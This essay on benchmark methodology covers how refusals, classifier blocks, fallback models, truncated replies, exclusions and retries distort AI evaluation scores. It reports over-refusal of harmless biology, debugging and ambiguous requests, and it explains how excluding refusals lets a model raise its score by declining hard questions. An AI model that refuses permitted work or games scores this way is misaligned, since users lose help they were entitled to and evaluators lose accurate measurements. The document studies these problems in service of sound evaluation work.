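Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). The company has since retrained the classifier to let through more harmless questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results. In its own testing, this reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a different model handles the request, by about 85% across its products. Requests that could serve both medicine and weapons development, including professional work in virology and toxicology, still went to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5.

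The change probably raised Fable 5's raw scores on medical exams, but the size of the increase can't be worked out from the 85% figure, because that figure describes the questions Anthropic's users ask and a benchmark may contain a very different mix. Anyone who cites the 99.4% refusal rate on RareBench should at least give the date of the test, because the classifier that produced those refusals may no longer exist.

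A classifier update can also lower a score. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and restored access in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model then scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Almost all of the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, barely changed. Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier sending harmless debugging requests to Opus 4.8. The results fit that explanation, but a direct test would require running the same model with the old classifier.

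Evaluators faced the same choice with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives one score with fallback-assisted tasks counted normally and another with all of them counted as failures. Readers can use the number of assisted tasks to calculate a third score, for the tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone.

| Test | Assisted tasks count | Assisted tasks fail | Only unassisted tasks |
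|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 85.0% (227 of 267) | 79.0% (211 of 267) | 86.5% (211 of 244) |
| SRE Bench (keeping systems running) | 22.9% (60 of 262) | 10.7% (28 of 262) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |

The choice of scoring rule makes little difference on Terminal-Bench but changes the score fourfold on SRE Bench, where a fallback model was used on 74% of tasks. Fable 5.1's 41.8% on the 67 unassisted SRE Bench tasks is a poor estimate of its score on the full benchmark, because those tasks may well have been easier. The overall index again reflected little of the difference between rules, falling only from 67.87% to 66.85%.

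The refusal rate also depends on the agent's scaffold. LatchBio, a biology software company, reported results for Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a scaffold called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code generally produced more refusals than Pi, so neither scaffold produces more refusals across both models. Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after about four commands. A block at that point also wastes the work already done, which a count of refusals doesn't measure.

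### Whether a refusal should count as wrong

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, so a score that excludes refusals doesn't measure the service the user would get. Fable 5, for example, answered almost none of the RareBench cases. For a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant in July 2026, that mattered much more than how well the model might have done if it had answered.

Leaving them out also rewards a model for avoiding hard questions. Suppose a model has answered A questions and got C right. If it had instead declined one on which its chance of being right was p, its expected answered-only accuracy would have been

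(C − p) / (A − 1)

If a harness leaves refusals out of the score, a model raises its expected score by declining a question when its chance of answering correctly, p, is lower than its accuracy on the questions it attempts, C / A. A model that is right 80% of the time could therefore raise its score by declining every question on which it was less than 80% sure.

A fixed denominator removes the incentive to decline questions, as long as refusals stay in it. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, computes every model's accuracy on the same 12,484 questions. It excludes 93 others only because the health ministry had withdrawn the question or published no usable answer. These exclusions don't depend on the models' replies, so a model can't get a question excluded by declining it.

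However, raw accuracy has the opposite fault. It gives the same zero to a wrong answer and to "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. In medicine a wrong answer is usually worse, since a doctor can look up something the software admits it doesn't know. Epstein therefore never counts a declined question as correct, but reports the share of wrong answers given without declining as a separate measure of safety. The difference can be large between models with similar accuracy:

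| Model on AusClinBench | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% |

A single score can separate wrong answers from abstentions by giving 1 point for each correct answer, 0 for each abstention and −k for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its probability p of being right satisfies p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k). With k = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Kimi K2.6 would then score 38.3 and Mistral Large 19.2, although their raw accuracies differ by about two points. The right value of k depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which benchmark designers can only guess for most users.

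The argument for separating refusals from errors is that whether a model can answer a question is different from whether users receive its answer. The MedQA results show how a researcher tracking progress could mistake the effect of a new classifier for a loss of knowledge. The mistake would be more serious in a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. If a classifier blocks every task and the harness records zeros, a capable model looks harmless, even though it could still do the tasks if the classifier later failed.

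Both arguments are right about their own question, but they support different headline scores. A ranking of products should count a refusal as a failure, or state that a second model answered. To support a claim about what a model knows, an evaluation should exclude the questions it refused and report rival models' scores on the same remaining questions. The case for separate reporting is even stronger for abstentions, because users also want to know how well the model judges when to decline.

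A blocked reply is weaker evidence about the model than a refusal. Training shapes what the model refuses, but a block comes from a classifier, which the provider can change without changing the model. If a harness counts both in one refusal rate, developers can't tell from that rate whether to retrain the model or adjust the classifier.

### Refusals that change after a follow-up

A model that refuses a request may still help later in the conversation. In one example from *Useless but Safe* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to imitate a public figure on social media. A model might reasonably suspect a scam and decline. The user then explains that the question is for a marketing course. A harness that scores only the first reply gives the same mark to a model that now offers useful, harmless advice and to one that repeats its refusal.

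CarryOnBench is a benchmark of 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. Another model plays the user in 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns. Each request has a checklist, averaging 18 items, of harmless information that would meet the user's need. A judge model checks every reply against the checklist, and any-turn scoring gives the conversation credit for each item that any reply covered.

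The researchers tested 14 models under four conditions. The table gives the checklist scores of five of them.

| Model | First reply only | Purpose stated at the start | Follow-ups that explain the purpose | Follow-ups that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 35.7% | 37.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
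| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% |

When the user stated the purpose at the start, first-reply scores at least doubled in nearly every case. The low scores without a stated purpose therefore came largely from the models' caution about an ambiguous request, and only partly from a lack of knowledge. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick looked almost equally unhelpful in their first replies, but their scores were more than 15 points apart after the user explained the purpose.

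Zheng and colleagues emphasise that 13 of the 14 models scored higher over several turns with an explanation than in one turn with the purpose stated. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring rule, since several replies can cover more of a checklist than one. The last column is a fairer comparison because those conversations also had several replies. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the extra turns alone raised the score by 19 points, and the explanations added another 26. For GPT-OSS-120B, nearly all the gain came from the explanations.

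Their label for models that rarely update, "utility lock-in", is harder to accept. They apply it to DeepSeek-V3.1 because it scored about the same after explanations (66.3%) as it did with the purpose stated at the start (67.6%). But its first replies scored only 29.6%, so it did respond to the explanations.

Their "hard refusal" category needs careful interpretation too, because it covers any first reply that met none of the checklist items, including one that tried to help but missed the point. Conversations that began this way improved the most after an explanation, which is partly to be expected because they had the most room to improve.

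The extra help came with higher harmfulness ratings. Another judge rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as harmful, and each conversation received the highest rating among its replies. After explanations, the average rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Taking the highest of several ratings raises the score by itself, and Qwen3-Next-80B reached 3.3 even without explanations. A first-turn refusal was a poor predictor of the whole conversation's safety, since average harmfulness ended between 3.0 and 3.3 whether the model had begun by refusing or by helping.

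All the users in CarryOnBench are honest, so the benchmark can't show whether a model that accepts an explanation is too trusting. A developer would need to compare its results with those from a test with malicious users. For honest users, though, the results give a good reason not to end a conversation at the first refusal. An agent in Inspect ends it there unless the developer has turned on retries. Blocks need different handling. Bricken and colleagues warn that resending the same request only triggers the block again, because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

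## Excluding and retrying replies and conversations

Refusals, unreadable replies and truncated replies can leave a test item without a score. The harness can then count the item as wrong, leave it out of the calculation, or rerun part of the test. Leaving items out is called filtering, and it raises the same problem as people not responding to a survey, because the items that remain may not be typical.

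### When leaving items out is harmless

Let u be the share of items without a score, a the answered-only accuracy, and m the accuracy the model would have had on the missing items. Then

accuracy on all items = (1 − u)a + um

and answered-only accuracy is too high by

a − [(1 − u)a + um] = u(a − m)

Excluding missing items doesn't change accuracy if the model would have done equally well on them. A server fault that loses every tenth conversation, whatever the question, comes close to this. Dropping those conversations makes the score slightly less precise but doesn't bias it. A token cap mostly cuts off replies to hard questions, so excluding those replies inflates the score. If 10% of items are missing, and the model scores 80% on the rest but would have scored only 30% on the missing ones, answered-only accuracy is 5 points too high.

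The value of m can vary widely between models and tests. Among the unreadable replies studied by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, m was about 30% for one model and 78% for another on a different test. Exclusions that don't depend on the replies, such as the withdrawn exam questions in JMed48k, avoid the problem because they remove the same items for every model.

### Bounds on the missing part

Even with no information about the missing items, m must lie between 0 and 1. Substituting those two values gives

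(1 − u)a ≤ accuracy on all items ≤ (1 − u)a + u

The lower bound is raw accuracy, and the distance between the bounds is u. For instance, Fable 5's refusals on MedQA leave a range from 79.7% to 97.2%. The bounds don't include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of questions.

In the invented case below, two models take the same test of 1,000 questions.

| Invented data | Model A | Model B |
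|---|---|---|
| Questions with a score | 900 | 800 |
| Correct | 720 | 680 |
| Raw accuracy | 72% | 68% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Bounds for all 1,000 questions | 72% to 82% | 68% to 88% |

Model A could be 14 points ahead or 16 points behind, so the two models cannot be ranked. Model A would be certain to lead only if its lead in raw accuracy were larger than Model B's unscored share, but its lead is 4 points and Model B's unscored share is 20%.

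An evaluator can narrow the bounds by reading a random sample of the unscored replies to estimate m. This works for replies that contain an answer the parser missed. Refusals and replies cut off early usually contain no answer, so the evaluator can learn more only by running those items again.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) gave five open-weight models 200 GSM8K questions, each in its published wording and in two new wordings. A model that did better on the published wording might have seen it in training. But a cap of 320 tokens cut off many replies. For three of the models, they compared dropping every question that had a truncated reply, calculating worst-case bounds, and rerunning the test with a cap of 768 tokens. The table gives the advantage of the published wording in percentage points.

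| Model | First run | Truncated questions dropped | Worst-case bounds | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | +1.5 | −0.8 | −24.5 to +25.8 | +0.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +4.5 | +4.3 | −10.5 to +17.8 | +3.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.8 | +1.6 | −9.8 to +12.5 | −0.3 |

The distance between the upper and lower bounds on a difference is the sum of the two unscored shares. The cap cut off 24.5% of OLMo-2's replies to the published wording and 25.8% of its replies to the new wordings, so its bounds are 50.3 points apart. Opoku and Banahene concluded that the bounds were too wide to settle anything and that only a rerun could.

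Dropping the questions gave results within 2 points of the rerun, probably because the cap affected both wordings about equally and the errors mostly cancelled out. The close agreement may also be partly luck, because the estimates have margins of error of roughly 3 to 6 points. The cap affected the models' accuracy much more than it affected the difference between wordings. OLMo-2's accuracy on the published questions rose from 72.0% to 86.5% in the rerun, though the rerun also used a more flexible parser.

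### Comparing models on the same questions

In the invented case, answered-only accuracy compares the models on different questions. Model A's 80% covers the 900 questions it answered, and Model B's 85% covers the 800 it answered. A common-item comparison uses only the questions that both models answered. Suppose there are 750 such questions, and Model A gets 660 of them right and Model B gets 640.

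| Questions (invented data) | Number | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answered | 750 | 660 (88.0%) | 640 (85.3%) |
| Only A answered | 150 | 60 (40.0%) | No answer |
| Only B answered | 50 | No answer | 40 (80.0%) |
| Neither answered | 50 | No answer | No answer |

Model A is now ahead. Its answered-only accuracy was lower because it attempted 150 hard questions that Model B skipped.

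Answered-only accuracy estimates how often a model is right when it answers, which helps users decide how far to trust its answers. The common-item comparison estimates which model is better on questions that both answer. It removes the penalty for attempting harder questions, but it doesn't show which model would have done better on the other 250.

The common set also depends on which models are compared. Adding a third model that answers only 300 questions would shrink the set to 300 at most and change the scores of the first two. One model's truncated replies shrank the common set in a similar way in the GPQA-Diamond comparison by Guedes de Souza and Panisson. Comparing models two at a time keeps more questions, but each comparison covers a different set, so model A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

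### Failures of the model and failures of the judge

Some harnesses exclude an item or keep it depending on what went wrong. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic maths problem, such as adding or sorting a list of numbers. They report that their parser failed on 1.3% of replies, which they excluded when calculating accuracy. If a model had that failure rate and scored 70% on the remaining replies, its accuracy on all items would be between 69.1% and 70.4%, so excluding the failures would make little difference.

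Srivastava and colleagues' reason for excluding the replies is less convincing. They describe the failures as "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations". Of these failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were broken output, such as one character repeated endlessly. This seems a better reason to count the replies as wrong, because a user would get no clear answer from most of them either.

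The average could also hide differences between models. Qwen3-0.6B followed the requested format in 83.9% of its replies, and Qwen3-14B did so in 99.3%. The parser could read other formats too, but the share of replies it couldn't read probably still varied between models.

More seriously, the paper describes a parser that accepts an answer to a division problem only if it is close to the true result, and a list only if the model has sorted it correctly. Taken literally, these rules would treat wrong answers as unreadable and exclude them. That would push accuracy on those tasks towards 100%, which is why an exclusion rule should never depend on whether the answer is right. However, the paper's pseudocode counts every reply in the total, so it's unclear whether the harness applied the exclusion as described.

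AskBench treats the tested model's failures differently from the judge's. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built the benchmark by removing a necessary detail from existing questions or adding a false claim to them. The tested model can ask about the problem before answering. A judge model plays the user, grades the final answer and returns its verdict in a structured format. If the harness still can't read the verdict after several retries, it drops the item. But if the tested model answers a multiple-choice question without naming a single option on its last line, the harness marks the answer wrong.

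Excluding these items seems fair, since the tested model isn't responsible for a malformed verdict from the judge. But the missing items may not be random, because long or strange replies could be more likely to confuse the judge. The effect is probably small. In a stricter version of the test, the accuracies on questions with a missing detail are consistent with totals of 397 to 399 items, rather than the full 400. Three missing items could change a score by at most 0.75 points.

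Exclusion would be much less useful for another result from the stricter version, in which the model's first reply must only ask for clarification. Of 400 questions containing false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 387 immediately and scored 1.0% overall, compared with 84.0% under the ordinary rules. If the harness had excluded those 387 conversations, the score would have been based on only the other 13, and the bounds on the score for all 400 would have been 1% and about 98%.

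### Removing failures by fault

In a longer conversation, the user or the software can cause a failure that has little to do with the tested model. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, removed such failures from conversations in which GPT-5.2 acted as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. They compared 483 conversations with human users against conversations with several kinds of simulated user. If S is the number of successes and F the number of failures caused by the agent, then

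adjusted success = S / (S + F)

With human users, this adjustment raised the agent's success rate from 0.61 to 0.75, which means it removed about 19 of every 100 conversations. Users caused 21% of all failures, or about 8 in every 100 conversations, which leaves about 11 caused by the environment. These counts are approximate because the paper averages its figures over the airline and retail tasks.

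The formula removes only failures, so it can't lower the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 56 of 80 conversations (70%) with competent users. In 20 others, the user makes a serious mistake, but the agent still succeeds in 10. Removing the 10 failures gives an adjusted rate of 66 / 90, or 73.3%. Removing all 20 conversations gives 70%. Removing all 20 is better for estimating how the agent does with competent users, as long as the mistakes happened equally often on easy and hard tasks.

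The adjustment brought two very different success rates close together. With a basic simulated user played by Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the agent's success rate rose from 40% to 84%. When Gemini played users based on real conversations, it rose from 73% to 85%. But the first adjusted rate excludes about 52% of conversations, and the second only about 14%. If the excluded conversations could have either succeeded or failed with a better user or environment, the success rate over all conversations could be anywhere from 40% to 92% in the first case and from 73% to 87% in the second. Kantharuban and Mueller warn that the adjusted rates compare separately selected samples instead of one common set.

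The adjusted rate also depends on how fault is assigned for each failure. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each failed conversation with the task instructions and success criteria, then labeled the main cause. A researcher reviewed three batches of 100 labels, refined the categories after each batch, and changed only one label in the last.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the labels were 99% accurate, because the researcher reviewed labels the model had already assigned, which makes it easier to agree with a doubtful one. A fairer test would have had two people label the same failures without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

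Some of the published examples are clear. In one, the simulated user approved a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never had a chance to make the change. Others are debatable:

- A user gave a first name, a postcode and the user ID "noah_ito_3850", but never stated a surname separately. The agent kept asking for it, and the label blames the agent for not using the information it had.
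- A user switched between several identities, and the agent revealed another customer's orders. Both had gone wrong, but the label names only the agent.
- A conversation reached the length limit while a user was still asking about prices. The label blames the environment, although a more efficient agent might have finished in time.

With 61 successes and 20 agent failures in every 100 conversations, wrongly excluding four of those failures would raise the adjusted rate from about 75% to 79%. A few doubtful labels could therefore change the result of a comparison between agents, especially if one agent often reaches the length limit.

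### Retrying the judge or the model

Retrying a failed step can avoid the need to exclude a reply or conversation. If a judge returns a malformed verdict, the harness can send it the same reply again without giving the tested model another chance. The tested model may do better the second time, however, if the harness asks it for a new reply.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) specify limits for the first kind of retry in *MAIGO*. They trained models to do better on sharded tasks and tested them with a simulator, a separate model that played the user, classified replies and extracted answers. The harness allowed up to four attempts to get correctly structured output from the simulator and up to three to extract an answer. An item that still failed counted as wrong, even when the evaluation software had caused the error.

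This rule is stricter than AskBench's. It keeps the number of items fixed, so a model can't gain from failed extractions, but it can lose points for an error it didn't make. The extractor ran at temperature 0, so an identical request would usually produce the same malformed output. The extra attempts probably help more with timeouts than with replies the extractor can't handle.

To check whether the extractor and classifier had created the improvement from training, Zheng and colleagues matched the models' final GSM8K replies directly against the reference answers. The trained model scored 79.91% and the original model 63.00%, a gain of 16.91 points, compared with 12.21 points under the standard scoring. The extractor and classifier evidently had not created the improvement, but the scoring method changed its size by almost 5 points.

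Retrying a judge avoids biasing the results only if the reason for the retry doesn't depend on the verdict. Suppose a judge has an independent 5% chance of passing an incorrect reply each time it is called. A harness that called it up to three times, stopping at the first pass, would accept 14.3% of incorrect replies.

Resampling the tested model can have a much larger effect. Suppose that on every question a model has a 50% chance of a correct answer, a 20% chance of a wrong one and a 30% chance of a reply that the harness can't score. With up to k attempts, stopping at the first scorable reply gives

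score = c(1 − vᵏ) / (1 − v)

where c is the chance of a correct answer and v is the chance of an unscorable reply. Stopping only at a correct answer gives 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

| Attempts allowed (invented data) | Stop at the first scorable reply | Stop at the first correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 87.5% |
| No limit | 71.4% | 100% |

The first rule moves the score towards answered-only accuracy, which is 50 / 70, or 71.4%. Under the second, even a mediocre model gets full marks if it has enough tries. Neither increase means the model is more capable. Models that often fail to produce a scorable reply gain more from the first rule than models that always answer, so retries can change a ranking.

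Resampling until a reply is scorable keeps more questions in the test, but it can select unusually good replies. If a model reaches the token cap mainly when it is confused, the replies that finish will come from its better attempts. A retried score is appropriate for a product that retries automatically, as long as the evaluation uses the same retry limit. For other purposes, the score from the first attempt is more informative, with the number of retries and the reason for each reported alongside it.

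A connection that fails before the model produces any output is a reasonable exception, because there is no reply to reject. Timeouts need more care, since long replies are more likely to cause them.

### Rules chosen after seeing the replies

Each of these choices lets an evaluator influence the result. In the invented case, Model A scores higher on raw accuracy and on common items, while Model B scores higher on answered-only accuracy. Someone who had seen all three results could choose the rule that makes their preferred model win and justify that rule afterward.

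To guard against this, Opoku and Banahene registered their questions, token cap, parser and analysis before testing any model. The registered rules then worked badly for two of the five models. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the 320-token cap on 40.7% of its replies and Qwen2.5-7B on 29.8%. The two models used the answer phrase that the parser expected in only 2.7% and 8.8% of replies, respectively, because they usually put the answer in a box.

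Before rerunning these models, the researchers logged a change to the rules. The new run would allow 768 tokens and accept boxed answers, and they would report its results alongside the original ones.

| Model | Accuracy, registered rules | Accuracy, rerun | Advantage of published wording, registered | Advantage, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5% | 69.5% | −2.5 points | −4.0 points |
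| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 93.0% | −0.5 points | −0.8 points |

Both accuracies rose by 22 points, but the main conclusion was still that neither model did clearly better on the published wording. The rerun changed both the cap and the parser, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

The rerun is clearly the better estimate of how well these models do school maths. Registration lets readers see both results and know that the researchers chose the new rules before they saw the new scores, but it didn't make the original rules right. The researchers did know the first scores, which were well below published figures for the same models. A harness error that raised the scores to a plausible level might have been harder to notice.

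On a different test in the same study, an evaluator who ran two versions and published only one could have put either of two models first. The test used 200 science questions from ARC. The registered method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options. OLMo-2-7B came first with 62.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B came third with 59.0%. In a second run, which the researchers also declared in advance, each model wrote the letter of its answer. Qwen2.5-7B came first with 90.0%, and OLMo-2-7B fell to fourth with 77.5%.

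A small trial run can catch many of these problems before the main test. Opoku and Banahene recommend letting models finish their answers and checking that they follow the format before scoring. If a cap truncates 30% of a model's replies, the chance that 20 randomly chosen trial replies include no truncated ones is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. The trial should use questions that won't count towards the final score.

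Parsers are harder to settle in advance, because models can format their answers in unexpected ways. Srivastava and colleagues revised their parser repeatedly as they tested more than 40 models, adding new patterns after reading replies it had parsed incorrectly. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the parser may work best on the models whose failures the researchers studied most closely. Testing the finished parser on new replies from every model would show whether it does. Rescoring all the saved replies with the final version would at least apply the same rules to every model.
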